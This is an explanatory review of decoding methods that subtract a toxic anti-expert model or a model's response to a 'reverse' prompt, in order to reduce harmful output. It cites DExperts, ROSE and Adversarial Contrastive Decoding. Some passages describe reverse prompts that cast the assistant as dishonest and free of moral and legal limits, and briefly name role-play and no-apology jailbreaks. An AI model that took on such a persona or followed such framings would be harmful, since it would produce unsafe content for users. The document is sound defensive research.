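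A penalty at the last token cannot change the opening. Half the answers still start with A, the risky opening, and 29 percent of those end in harm, compared with 1 percent of those that start with B. Overall, 14.8 percent of answers are harmful, nearly twice the target. More than a third of all answers now start with A and end harmlessly, up from a tenth in the base model.

An anti-expert language model does better than this, because its probability for an opening reflects how texts with that opening tend to end. In this example, a perfect harm-seeking policy makes harmful texts 10 times as likely before rescaling, so it starts with A 81 percent of the time. Subtracting it at α = 1 lowers the probability of starting with A to 19 percent, before the model has written any ending. The final harm rate is 6.3 percent, which is much closer to the target and slightly below it.

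Token-by-token subtraction over-suppresses openings that could lead to either harmful or harmless text, like the first words of an answer about how a poison works. The whole-text rule multiplies an opening's probability by the average penalty on its endings, while subtraction divides it by the average boost that the harm-seeking policy gives those endings. Suppose an opening leads to harm half the time, and harmful endings have a penalty of 0.1 and a boost of 10, while harmless endings have 1 for both. The whole-text rule then multiplies the opening's probability by 0.55, the average of 0.1 and 1, but subtraction divides it by 5.5, the average of 10 and 1, which is the same as multiplying by 0.18. The two calculations agree for openings that always or never lead to harm.

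### Correcting the drift with several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo is a standard statistical method for correcting this kind of error. The program writes several drafts, called particles, in parallel. After each token, it updates each draft's weight to correct for the difference between the token-by-token rule and the whole-text target. From time to time, it drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high weights before continuing.

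In the example with the last-token penalty, the penalised probabilities of the endings add up to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 after opening A and 0.91 after opening B. The token-by-token rule discards these totals when it rescales, while sequential Monte Carlo keeps them as weights. With enough drafts, A's share of the output becomes 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.91), or 23.5 percent, the same as under the whole-text rule.

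In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), Loula, LeBrun and colleagues call the token-by-token version the local product and the whole-text version the global product. The local product would be exact if the program could score each partial text by the average score of its possible completions, but computing that average is usually intractable. They tested the correction on writing database queries, Python code, formal descriptions of a goal, and molecules in a text notation. They used grammar rules and automatic checks, such as running the unfinished code, instead of extra models.

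With 10 drafts and only the grammar rules, adding the weights raised accuracy on database queries from 55.9 to 59.7 percent and a drug-likeness score for the molecules from 0.189 to 0.228. It made no significant difference to the goal descriptions. Loula and colleagues also estimated how far the output was from the global product on one representative problem per task. In all four tasks, the uncorrected output was significantly further away than the corrected output. They describe the accuracy gains as modest and suggest that the local product may do more damage in ordinary prose.

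A small test by Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, supports that suggestion. They multiplied GPT-2's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" by its predictions after "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. The local product gave too much weight to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either beginning, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that directly asked for a physicist and author. The global product's scores had a correlation of 0.958 with these scores, compared with 0.090 for the local product's.

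On practical tasks the difference shrank again. When Chan and colleagues combined two prompts to make the model Phi-4 sort words alphabetically, the local product was right 26.2 percent of the time and the corrected version 28.5 percent, with margins of error that just overlap. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which multiplies one model's predictions for an answer across several lines of reasoning, reports even less benefit. There, the whole-text correction mostly changed surface wording rather than success at the task. A single model's predictions on a single question probably agree on most tokens, which leaves little to correct.

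A harmful persona or a toxic anti-expert should disagree with the base model more often, so the gap could be larger for harm. But these studies multiply predictions or enforce rules, and none subtracts a model of harm. Chan and colleagues warn in a footnote that their standard way of scoring drafts does not suit some contrastive combinations, such as the squared difference between two models' probabilities, which can be zero for an opening and positive for its continuations.

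The correction can't fix a bad anti-expert either. It favours drafts that are much more probable under the base model than under the anti-expert. If the anti-expert wrongly gives polite text a low probability, a more faithful sampler will favour polite text even more.

### How accurate each step has to be

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) proved a bound on how far stepwise guidance can drift. In their setting, every partial text has a score, and the program chooses each next piece with a probability proportional to the base model's probability times the score of the extended text. Token-by-token subtraction fits this description, where the score is (base / anti-expert)^α for the text so far.

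A perfect score for a partial text equals the average score of its one-step extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Let 1 + ε be the largest factor by which any score misses that average. Zhu and Lu's theorem is that after t steps, the probability of any event, such as a harmful answer, differs from its target by at most

2 × t × ε

The permitted error per step is therefore inversely proportional to the length of the answer. For a 500-token answer, guaranteeing a harm rate within 5 percentage points of its target requires an ε of 0.00005. At an ε of 0.001, the bound reaches 1 and no longer constrains the harm rate.

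Subtraction rarely comes near such values. At α = 1, the average score changes at each step by a factor equal to the sum of p²/q over all tokens, where p is the base model's probability and q is the anti-expert's. That sum equals 1 only if the two models agree on every token, in which case subtraction has no effect. In the example with two openings, the sum is 2.3, so ε is 1.3 and the guarantee is vacuous.

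The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and the actual error can be far smaller. In that example, token-by-token subtraction missed the right share of opening A by only about 5 percentage points. Zhu and Lu interpret the bound as a threshold beyond which simple guidance stops helping, but an upper bound alone does not establish that. For long answers, theory neither guarantees that token-by-token subtraction stays near its target nor proves that it must drift far.

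### What the corrections cost

Extra drafts take extra time. Chan and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B writing structured data. One answer took 0.33 seconds from the model alone, 1.93 seconds from a local product of two prompts, 4.62 seconds with 10 drafts and 19.54 seconds with 75. For models with different vocabularies, they had to work byte by byte, and 10 drafts took 76 to 155 seconds. Accuracy in sampling the global product stopped improving noticeably at around 10 to 25 drafts. Loula and colleagues found that their automatic checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

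The theoretical guarantees require much more computation. Zhu and Lu proved that, in the worst case, the time any sampler needs to come reasonably close to the target grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. With ε at 0.1 and 500 steps, that expression is about 60 trillion. If ε is small enough, on the order of 1/T, the time that suffices for sequential Monte Carlo grows only with the square of T, but it also grows with the sixth power of the largest factor by which one step can change the score. If a single token can change the score tenfold, that multiplies the time by a million.

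Zhu and Lu also analyse Metropolis–Hastings, which generates a complete new answer and then replaces the old one with a probability that depends on the weights. Its running time grows with the cube of the answer's length, but greater precision adds far less running time than it does with sequential Monte Carlo.

A sampler needs fewer drafts when it can better predict where each next token will lead. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied outputs that must follow a strict format, such as function calls and database queries. They fitted a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and used it to estimate which next tokens were likely to lead to a valid ending. Their sampler came close to the global target with significantly fewer drafts than one that only blocked tokens that were already invalid. The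 method needs a rule that a simple machine can check token by token, which exists for a data format but not for harm.

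## Experiments with anti-experts trained on toxic text

DExperts (Liu et al., 2021), the best-known test of subtraction, makes no correction for drift. It combines logits one token at a time and stops each text after 20 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to build up. Its models are weak by today's standards, but later papers still use its results as a baseline.

### DExperts on toxic text

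Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). Their main anti-expert was a copy of the same model trained on the toxic comments, and their main expert was a copy trained on the non-toxic ones. They picked 10,000 non-toxic sentence beginnings at random from REALTOXICITYPROMPTS and had each system continue each one 25 times. They chose α = 2 after examining the tradeoff between toxicity and fluency.

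In the table, toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. Diversity is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

| System | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
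| Further training on clean web text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| Anti-only subtraction | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

For each token, GeDi, a rival method, estimates the chance that the text stays non-toxic, raises that chance to a power, and multiplies the token's probability by the result. Exact removal would use a power of 1, but Liu and colleagues used the recommended power of 30, which may be why GeDi's text was so much less fluent.

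The full method cut the toxicity probability by three-quarters and raised perplexity by a little over a quarter. Subtracting the anti-expert alone removed somewhat less toxicity, doubled the perplexity and made the text more repetitive.

A prompt counts toward the toxicity probability if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so GPT-2 was less toxic than the first row suggests. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that about 3 percent of single continuations were toxic, and 0.128 would mean about half a percent. The true averages are higher if a few prompts produce most of the toxic continuations. The harm prior at the start of these texts was therefore probably a few percent, for which exact removal needs a strength of a few hundredths, but Liu and colleagues used 2. In theory, that strength should cause a good deal of over-suppression, but the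 experiment could not detect it because nobody measured whether harmless content survived.

One sample output hints that DExperts may steer away from sex as well as toxicity, though the two are different things. Given the start of a sentence about a couple taking "sexy pictures", GPT-2 continued with a sex scene, while DExperts produced an inoffensive continuation in which the man would "play drums on the rooftop patio with his band". The automatic scores would not reveal the difference between sex and toxicity very well, since the training comments and the scoring service came from the same Google unit and probably share a notion of toxicity.

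Human raters saw a smaller improvement. Three crowd workers judged each of 960 pairs of continuations, which compared DExperts with either plain GPT-2 or one of three rival methods. Against GPT-2, they rated DExperts less toxic 10 percent more often than they rated it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. A single continuation from either system is rarely toxic, so most pairs probably differed little in toxicity. The equal fluency rating suggests that readers barely notice a rise in perplexity from 25 to 32. The raters did not see any anti-only text.

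The same GPT-2 components also lowered the toxicity probability of Ada, a version of GPT-3, from 0.515 to 0.111. So toxicity can fall a lot without the shared starting model that the exact identity for whole answers assumes. Liu and colleagues did not report how this affected Ada's fluency.

With much smaller training sets of about 650 comments for each component, and about three minutes of training, DExperts still reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. A small team that wants to define harm differently could collect that many examples. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the published GPT-2 Small pair of components for a replication.

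### Does removing a bad trait produce the good one?

The toxicity test shows little about what kind of text subtraction produces, because text that isn't toxic can be about almost anything. Liu and colleagues' sentiment test shows more. They trained an expert on about 5,000 positive movie reviews and an anti-expert on about 4,700 negative ones. They then tried to get positive continuations from 2,500 negative prompts, sentence beginnings that plain GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. They also used 5,000 neutral prompts, which GPT-2 had continued positively about half the time. They used a sentiment classifier to judge the results.

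| System | Positive, from negative prompts | Positive, from neutral prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.0% | 50.0% | 29.3 |
| Anti-only subtraction | 4.4% | 60.7% | 46.0 |
| Positive expert alone | 43.8% | 79.8% | 64.3 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 36.4% | 94.5% | 45.8 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the full method ran at α = 3.2 and the anti-only version at 2.0. But their perplexities were almost identical, so anti-only subtraction reduced fluency about as much as the full method while having only about an eighth of its effect on negative prompts. It did no better at steering positive prompts toward negative continuations. When Liu and colleagues subtracted a model of positive reviews, 93.8 percent of continuations from positive prompts stayed positive, compared with 36.0 percent under the full method.

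This seems odd because the classifier labels every text either positive or negative, so exactly removing all the negative text would leave only positive text. On the negative prompts, part of the problem is that a strength of 2 is too low. If 95 percent of continuations are negative, exact removal needs a strength of 19.

Too low a strength can't explain the result on neutral prompts, however. About half the text there is negative and exact removal needs a strength of only 1, yet α = 2 still produced just 61 percent positive text. The anti-expert is the likelier cause. A model trained on negative movie reviews differs from GPT-2 in writing about movies as well as in being negative, and the subtraction acts on both differences. When Liu and colleagues sampled from their sentiment experts alone, the experts tended to turn every text towards movies.

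An anti-expert therefore models a kind of text in which harm is mixed with a subject, a style and an audience, rather than harm alone. Separating the harm from the rest requires a second model of similar text.

The sentiment test also matters for chat models, which should be useful as well as harmless. A safe and useful answer to a question about mixing cleaning products is a fairly specific target, like a positive continuation of a gloomy sentence, and steering away from dangerous answers may not reach it.

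### What the matched expert adds

Liu and colleagues did not expect the non-toxic expert's own writing to be especially clean. Sampled alone, the expert lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.520 to 0.464, and its perplexity was 40.6. Yet adding it to the anti-expert reduced toxicity and improved fluency, as one would expect if the expert mainly cancels the comment style.

*Goodtriever* (2023) found a similar pattern with a different method. It replaces the two trained models with searchable stores of toxic and non-toxic text, and adjusts the next-token predictions using stored passages similar to the current text. With GPT-2 Large, the toxic store alone gave a toxicity probability of 0.04 and a perplexity of 38.5. Adding the non-toxic store improved fluency, lowering perplexity to 27.1, but left the toxicity probability at 0.04.

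*STEER-Away* (Trache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared anti-only and paired steering on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Both components were prompts, with no extra training. One asked the model for careful, respectful language, and the other allowed it to insult people and stereotype groups. The questions came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people rated chatbots' answers. Trache scored each new answer on six Perspective attributes, such as insult and threat, and measured how far its scores were from those of the answer the PRISM user had accepted.

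At α = 2.2, anti-only steering reduced this distance by 9.6 percent and paired steering by 12.7 percent. The two methods differed more clearly in how much they lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model alone got 70.6 percent of questions right, compared with 68.5 percent under anti-only steering and 70.2 percent under paired steering.

One question was "why are fat people so lazy?" The anti-only answer mentioned stereotypes but offered fatigue and inactivity as possible explanations. The paired answer avoided the premise and said that people have different reasons for being active or inactive. Both methods steered the model away from insulting language, but neither answer challenged the question's insulting premise.

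These results agree with Liu and colleagues', but they are weaker evidence. The effect varied considerably between random samples of 240 questions. The distance also doesn't distinguish answers that are too polite from ones that are too rude, so a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean less toxicity. Trache did not test the respectful prompt without the subtraction. The prompt alone might have worked just as well, and it requires much less computation.

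### Changing the formula

Another way to limit the damage from a lone anti-expert is to change how its predictions enter the sum. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, left junk tokens alone and penalised only the tokens that the toxic model prefers. They multiplied the base probability p of each such token by

e^(100 × (p − q))

where q is the toxic model's probability. The exponent is always negative here, because q is larger than p.

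Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, presented DetoxiGen, which subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

p + α × (p − q)

Niu and colleagues' method uses the formula for exact removal, but with a fixed α in place of h / (1 − h), where h is the share of continuations that are harmful. They chose α = 5, which is the correct strength when five in six continuations are harmful. The method sets negative results to zero and results above 1 to 1, then rescales. It considers only tokens in the base model's 90 percent nucleus.

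The table applies both rules to the sentence that breaks off at "he grabbed", with the same invented probabilities as before.

| Next token | Base (p) | Anti-expert (q) | Exact removal, h = 0.3 | Exponential penalty | DetoxiGen, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.586 | 0.714 | 0.610 |
| her | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0 |
| keys | 0.19 | 0.0999 | 0.229 | 0.271 | 0.390 |
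| junk | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0 |

Neither rule promotes the junk token, but both give "her" almost no probability, even though four in ten of its continuations were harmless. At α = 5, DetoxiGen rules out every token whose probability under the toxic model is at least 1.2 times its probability under the base model.

The exponential penalty is also flawed because it depends on the difference between the two models' probabilities rather than their ratio. A common word with a probability of 30 percent in the base model and 31 percent in the toxic model loses nearly two-thirds of its probability before rescaling. A rare slur that rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, loses less than a tenth.

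Park and Rudzicz tested their rule on GPT-2 Small with 1,225 especially difficult prompts. They trained their toxic model on the most toxic 5 percent of a sample of OpenWebText, an open copy of the web pages from which GPT-2 learned. The penalty reduced the share of toxic outputs from 38.9 to 29.5 percent. Training the base model further on the cleanest 5 percent of the pages, without the penalty, reduced it to 11.2 percent, and adding the penalty to that model reduced it to 6.1 percent. The penalty was therefore much less effective than clean training, but using both worked best. Park and Rudzicz did not measure the effect on fluency.

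Niu and colleagues' results seem to challenge the idea that subtraction needs a matched expert. Their anti-expert was GPT-2 Large itself with 100 "virtual tokens" placed before the prompt, and they trained these tokens only on toxic comments. They report a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.5, compared with 0.128 and 32.4 for DExperts.

The toxicity half of that comparison is unsound because Niu and colleagues copied the DExperts scores from the 2021 paper, and Perspective had changed since then. In their own validation run, plain GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.400, well below the 0.520 they copied. Relative to 0.400, DetoxiGen reduced toxicity by about 71 percent, slightly less than the 75 percent that Liu and colleagues achieved from their own starting point.

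Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, had already warned against copying scores. When they rescored REALTOXICITYPROMPTS in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11, so a method could have earned credit under the old scoring for avoiding a harmless topic. When they rescored the outputs of several detoxification methods, most of the older ones, including DExperts, roughly kept their relative positions. Rankings based on scores from a single date are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons of scores from different years.

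Papers still copy old toxicity scores. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists plain GPT-2 Large at 0.254 beside the old score of 0.128 for DExperts, which makes DExperts look much less effective than it was. *Goodtriever*, which used newer scores, put a version of DExperts at 0.03.

DetoxiGen's fluency result is more credible because perplexity doesn't depend on Perspective. Perplexity rose by about a tenth, whereas it doubled under Liu and colleagues' anti-only subtraction. Niu and colleagues calculated DetoxiGen's perplexity over all the texts together, which may reduce the effect of a few very bad ones. A plausible reason for the smaller rise is that, before rescaling, subtracting probabilities at α = 5 can multiply a token's probability by at most 6, while subtracting logits has no such limit. Niu and colleagues say that probabilities also worked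 better than logits in their initial experiments, but they give no figures.

An anti-expert used without an expert works better when it is built on the same model it steers. When Niu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, the toxicity probability was 0.215 with an anti-expert built on GPT-2 Small and 0.115 with one built on GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues used an expert and an anti-expert together, and their small pair removed slightly more toxicity than their large pair (0.118 against 0.128). A small model's peculiarities largely cancel when both components share them, but remain in the result when there is only one component. Building the anti-expert on the base model is therefore only a partial substitute for a matched expert, since it cancels the differences that come from the model but not those that come from the training comments.

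### Letting disagreement set the strength

Some researchers subtract a toxic model when generating training data, then train other models on the result. *UniDetox* (2025) does this, and warns that text from direct subtraction often lacks coherence and correct grammar. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these problems with a gentler rule called Soft Contrastive Decoding, which they used to rewrite hateful posts as milder ones with a similar meaning. They then trained models on the rewritten posts, and those models ran without subtraction.

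At each token, their program measures how much the toxic model's predictions differ from the base model's and converts this into a strength between 0 and 1. The strength determines how many tokens to penalise, from 10 to half the vocabulary. The program picks the tokens whose probability is highest in the toxic model relative to the base model. It then lowers each of these tokens' logits by the strength times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit for that token, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

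Setting the strength automatically is useful because the penalty shrinks wherever the models' predictions are similar, as they might be in a recipe for lemon cake. But a difference in predictions is an unreliable sign of danger, since the models may differ on slang or punctuation. The size of the penalty is also partly arbitrary, because adding 5 to all of the toxic model's logits would change what the program subtracts without changing that model's probabilities.

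The rule worked well in Shao and colleagues' main test of its contribution. They rewrote the posts with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained GPT-2 XL on the results, and had it continue toxic statements about social groups. A classifier called Detoxify scored the continuations. For kinds of hate that the training posts covered, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability was 0.54 before training, 0.48 after training on posts rewritten with a prompt alone, and 0.26 when the rewriting also used soft subtraction. Both methods preserved the posts' meaning about equally well, and GPT-2 XL's perplexity was almost the same (15.8 and 15.9). This is good evidence that adding subtraction to a prompt can reduce toxicity further with little loss of fluency, at least for rewriting.

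It is less clear that the soft rule beats ordinary contrastive decoding. The table gives toxicity probabilities for three other models trained on rewritten posts, with the range across five versions of the soft rule.

| Model trained on the posts | Prompt alone | Ordinary contrastive decoding | Soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16–0.20 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.19 |
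| Falcon-7B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13–0.19 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that their method is better overall, but on LLaMA2-7B ordinary subtraction gave lower toxicity and lower perplexity. On OPT-6.7B, ordinary subtraction did no better than the prompt.

They also ran DExperts itself on four models, with the strength that gave the best detoxification.

| Model | Toxicity probability, alone | With DExperts | Perplexity, alone | With DExperts |
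|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 10.7 | 28.2 |

These reductions are much smaller than the three-quarters that Liu and colleagues reported, and the largest, on Falcon-7B, came with perplexity more than two and a half times as high. Harder prompts probably account for some of the gap, because Shao and colleagues started from toxic statements, while Liu and colleagues started from non-toxic sentences. The classifier and training data also differed, and researchers who run an older method as a baseline may not get its best results.

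## Experiments that subtract the model's own answer to a bad prompt

A negative prompt makes a chat model supply the unwanted predictions itself, so it does not require a model trained to produce unwanted text, as DExperts and its successors do. Most experiments with negative prompts date from 2023 to 2025. Many of the early ones used small models with little or no training to refuse harmful requests, and their results do not carry over well to models with such training.

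### One decoding step

Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour. The program prepares two inputs that both end with this request. The first begins with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) that tells the model to be safe. The second begins with a negative prompt. The model produces a set of logits for each input, and the program subtracts the second set from the first and uses the result to pick a token. It adds that token to both inputs and repeats the process.

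The second run therefore only predicts how a reckless assistant would continue the answer so far, and never writes a harmful letter of its own. Once that answer begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a reckless assistant would probably finish the apology, so the first few tokens probably matter most.

In the invented example below, the answer can start with "I" (as in "I can't help with that") or with "Dear", which begins the letter. The rule is safe run − α × negative run, with α = 0.5.

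| First token | Safety prompt | Negative prompt | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Dear | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The model would have written the letter under the safety prompt alone, and subtraction makes it refuse.

Like the rule in CARE, this one has no factor of 1 + α on the safe run. It ranks tokens exactly as anti-only subtraction does at a strength of α / (1 − α), so an α of 0.5 here is equivalent to an α of 1 in the usual formula, or γ = 2 in the notation of Sanchez and colleagues. The two rules choose the same tokens if the program always takes the top-ranked token. If it samples, this rule gives flatter probabilities and more random text.

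Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, timed a version of the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. It increased the average time per answer from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds, partly because the answers were about a tenth longer. Peak memory rose by only 4 percent because both runs use the same weights.

### Subtracting a missing instruction

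Sanchez and colleagues ran their test of harmless instructions on a small chatbot, GPT4All-J. They combined 25 edited system prompts with 46 user questions and sampled 1,740 pairs. For each pair they generated one answer normally and one with the default prompt subtracted, at a strength picked at random from 1 to 6.

Volunteers then cast 611 votes comparing the answers without knowing which was which. At γ = 3, they preferred the guided answer 75 percent of the time when judging how well it followed the system prompt. They found the two answers about equally relevant to the user's question, with 52 percent preferring the guided one. Relevance declined only at γ = 4 and above.

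Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and added the plausibility cutoff from contrastive decoding. Their negative prompt was the same conversation with either the system prompt or only the rules removed. They tested ten strengths, from γ = 1.1 to γ = 2.

Two of the five tests showed clear gains. In one, the model had to keep following its system prompt despite worked examples of unrelated tasks in the conversation, and its pass rate rose from 63.3 to 78.8 percent. In the other, the system prompt set precise requirements for the answer, and the rate rose from 66.6 to 77.2 percent. The gains on the other three tests were smaller and within the margins of error. All these figures are for the strength that worked best on each test, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit.

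Training improved the scores more than subtraction did. After Mu and colleagues trained the same model on good examples and then on pairs of better and worse answers, it scored 81.3 and 84.0 percent on those two tests without subtraction. Adding subtraction raised the scores by at most another 2.6 points, again within the margins of error.

These experiments show that subtraction can strengthen an instruction that a model follows only weakly. If the instruction is "be safe", strengthening it might reduce harm even when the subtracted run contains nothing harmful. A test of harmful negative prompts has to separate this effect from the effect of subtracting harmful content.

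### ROSE and its reverse prompts

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, were among the first to subtract a harmful persona. They used Llama 2's standard safety prompt, which asks for helpful answers with no harmful, unethical or illegal content, and wrote three "reverse" versions of it. One replaced key words with their opposites. Another replaced them with nonsense, making the assistant "a polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler". The third, which worked best, described a dishonest assistant that must answer everything and ignore moral and legal limits.

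The experiments covered ten models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on six safety benchmarks. Two benchmarks were multiple-choice, and in the other four, ChatGPT judged the models' written answers. The program always chose the highest-scoring token and used no plausibility cutoff. The table shows the percentage of safe answers from two sizes of Alpaca, an early chat model that learned from example instructions and had no separate training to refuse.

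| Model and test | Safety prompt | Reverse prompt | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, DangerousQA | 69.0 | 24.0 | 76.5 |
| Alpaca-7B, HarmfulQA | 66.7 | 36.8 | 75.5 |
| Alpaca-7B, XSTest (unsafe requests) | 76.5 | 63.0 | 88.0 |
| Alpaca-13B, DangerousQA | 71.5 | 18.0 | 85.0 |
| Alpaca-13B, HarmfulQA | 60.3 | 26.4 | 74.3 |
| Alpaca-13B, XSTest (unsafe requests) | 74.5 | 47.0 | 85.5 |

ROSE gained 7.5 to 14 points over the safety prompt alone. Both columns use the same safety prompt, so the comparison is fair. Human raters who compared Alpaca-7B's answers on DangerousQA also preferred those produced with ROSE.

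The gains may not have come from removing harm. Alpaca-7B gave safe answers to 25 percent of the DangerousQA questions with no system prompt and 24 percent with the reverse prompt, so the reverse prompt hardly made the model less safe than it was by default. Subtracting it may therefore have worked mainly by strengthening the safety prompt, much as Sanchez and colleagues strengthened an instruction to sound sad.

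Results with the juggler prompt support this reading on one benchmark, CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour. ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's score on it from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. Subtracting the juggler prompt produced about 80 percent of that gain, and subtracting an empty prompt produced about 70 percent. On SafetyBench, a larger multiple-choice test, the juggler prompt brought no gain and the empty prompt lowered the score by 3 to 5 points. The best reverse prompt raised it by about a point. So the harmful content of the reverse prompt does contribute to the gains, but only slightly on these two tests.

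Zhong and colleagues also found that ROSE gained more when the reverse prompt lowered the score more. They concluded that the method works best when the reverse prompt draws out bad answers. On models trained with human feedback, which is a common way to teach refusal, ROSE raised CValues scores by 0.06 points for Qwen-chat, 0.6 for InternLM-chat and 3.7 for Llama 2 chat. But a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of refusal, since the model only has to pick an option.

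General ability did not decline in these tests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points for two models. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares models' answers to ordinary requests, Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 37.3 to 43.2 percent and Vicuna-7B's from 48.2 to 52.8. The reverse prompt also invites unhelpful and false answers, so subtracting the model's response to it could plausibly improve ordinary answers.

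### Learning the two prompts

Hand-written prompts may not draw out a model's best or worst behaviour. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a short training procedure to find better ones. They had ChatGPT write 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions, and collected three answers to each from an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, whose training data had no safety examples. ChatGPT then labelled each answer as a refusal or an acceptance.

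They then converted a written safety prompt and its opposite, an adversarial prompt, into lists of numbers, the form in which a model processes text, and adjusted those numbers without changing the model. Adjusting the safety prompt made the model more likely to refuse unsafe instructions and less likely to accept them, and adjusting the adversarial prompt did the reverse. Both prompts also had to preserve normal answers to the safe instructions. The adjustment took less than three minutes for each model. They then ran the subtraction at α = 0.5, without a cutoff.

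Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, the average share of harmless answers rose from 71.4 percent with a written safety prompt to 92.4 percent with subtraction. The models that started lowest gained the most. Uncensored Llama 2 went from 50.4 to 92.2 percent, while Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, which started above 92 percent, gained about 5 points each.

As with ROSE, the result depended little on whether the subtracted prompt was harmful. With the written safety prompt kept, subtracting an empty prompt gave 85.4 percent and subtracting a written harmful prompt gave 84.4 percent.

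The most informative test swapped the two sides one at a time. These are the percentages of harmless answers for two uncensored models, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Normal run | Subtracted run | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety prompt | Nothing | 46 | 72 |
| Empty prompt | Learned adversarial prompt | 17 | 17 |
| Written safety prompt | Learned adversarial prompt | 84 | 90 |
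| Learned safety prompt | Empty prompt | 79 | 97 |
| Learned safety prompt | Written harmful prompt | 88 | 98 |
| Learned safety prompt | Learned adversarial prompt | 95 | 99 |

The second row is the closest to pure subtraction of harm. Without a safety prompt in the normal run, the model still gave harmful answers to about five in six requests after its response to the bad prompt was subtracted. The same subtraction worked well when the normal run included a safety prompt.

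The rule's arithmetic explains how this can happen. If we treat the first token as a choice between refusing and answering, then at α = 0.5 subtraction turns an answer into a refusal only when the odds of answering under the adversarial prompt exceed the square of the odds under the normal prompt. An unprompted model that favours answering by 9 to 1 would start refusing only if the adversarial prompt pushed those odds past 81 to 1. A safety prompt that brings the normal odds down to 1.5 to 1 lowers the threshold to 2.25 to 1, which an adversarial prompt can easily exceed.

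The learned prompts also helped against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Mistral-7B's share of harmless answers rose from 21 to 75 percent under a role-play jailbreak and from 44 to 96 percent under one that forbade apologies and disclaimers.

Zhao and colleagues checked usefulness on only three models, with 100 ordinary requests and 100 factual questions. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, the two uncensored Llamas kept their win rates, while Guanaco-7B's fell from 92 to 85 percent, which could be chance with only 100 requests. Truthfulness changed by at most 2 points.

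Neither team measured how often its model refused harmless requests. ChatGPT counted refusals as harmless, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent on the harmful requests. The XSTest benchmark includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but Zhong and colleagues reported scores only for its harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues printed a few good answers to harmless requests, which are weaker evidence than a refusal rate.

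### The 2026 re-evaluation

Si and colleagues, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, compared ROSE with other methods that need no training, using four chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. ROSE's results were worse than their overall summary suggests. They concluded that methods that adjust a model's output bring modest gains in safety and usually reduce usefulness only slightly. But that conclusion combines ROSE with DoLa, a much gentler method that contrasts predictions from different layers of one model and barely changed most scores.

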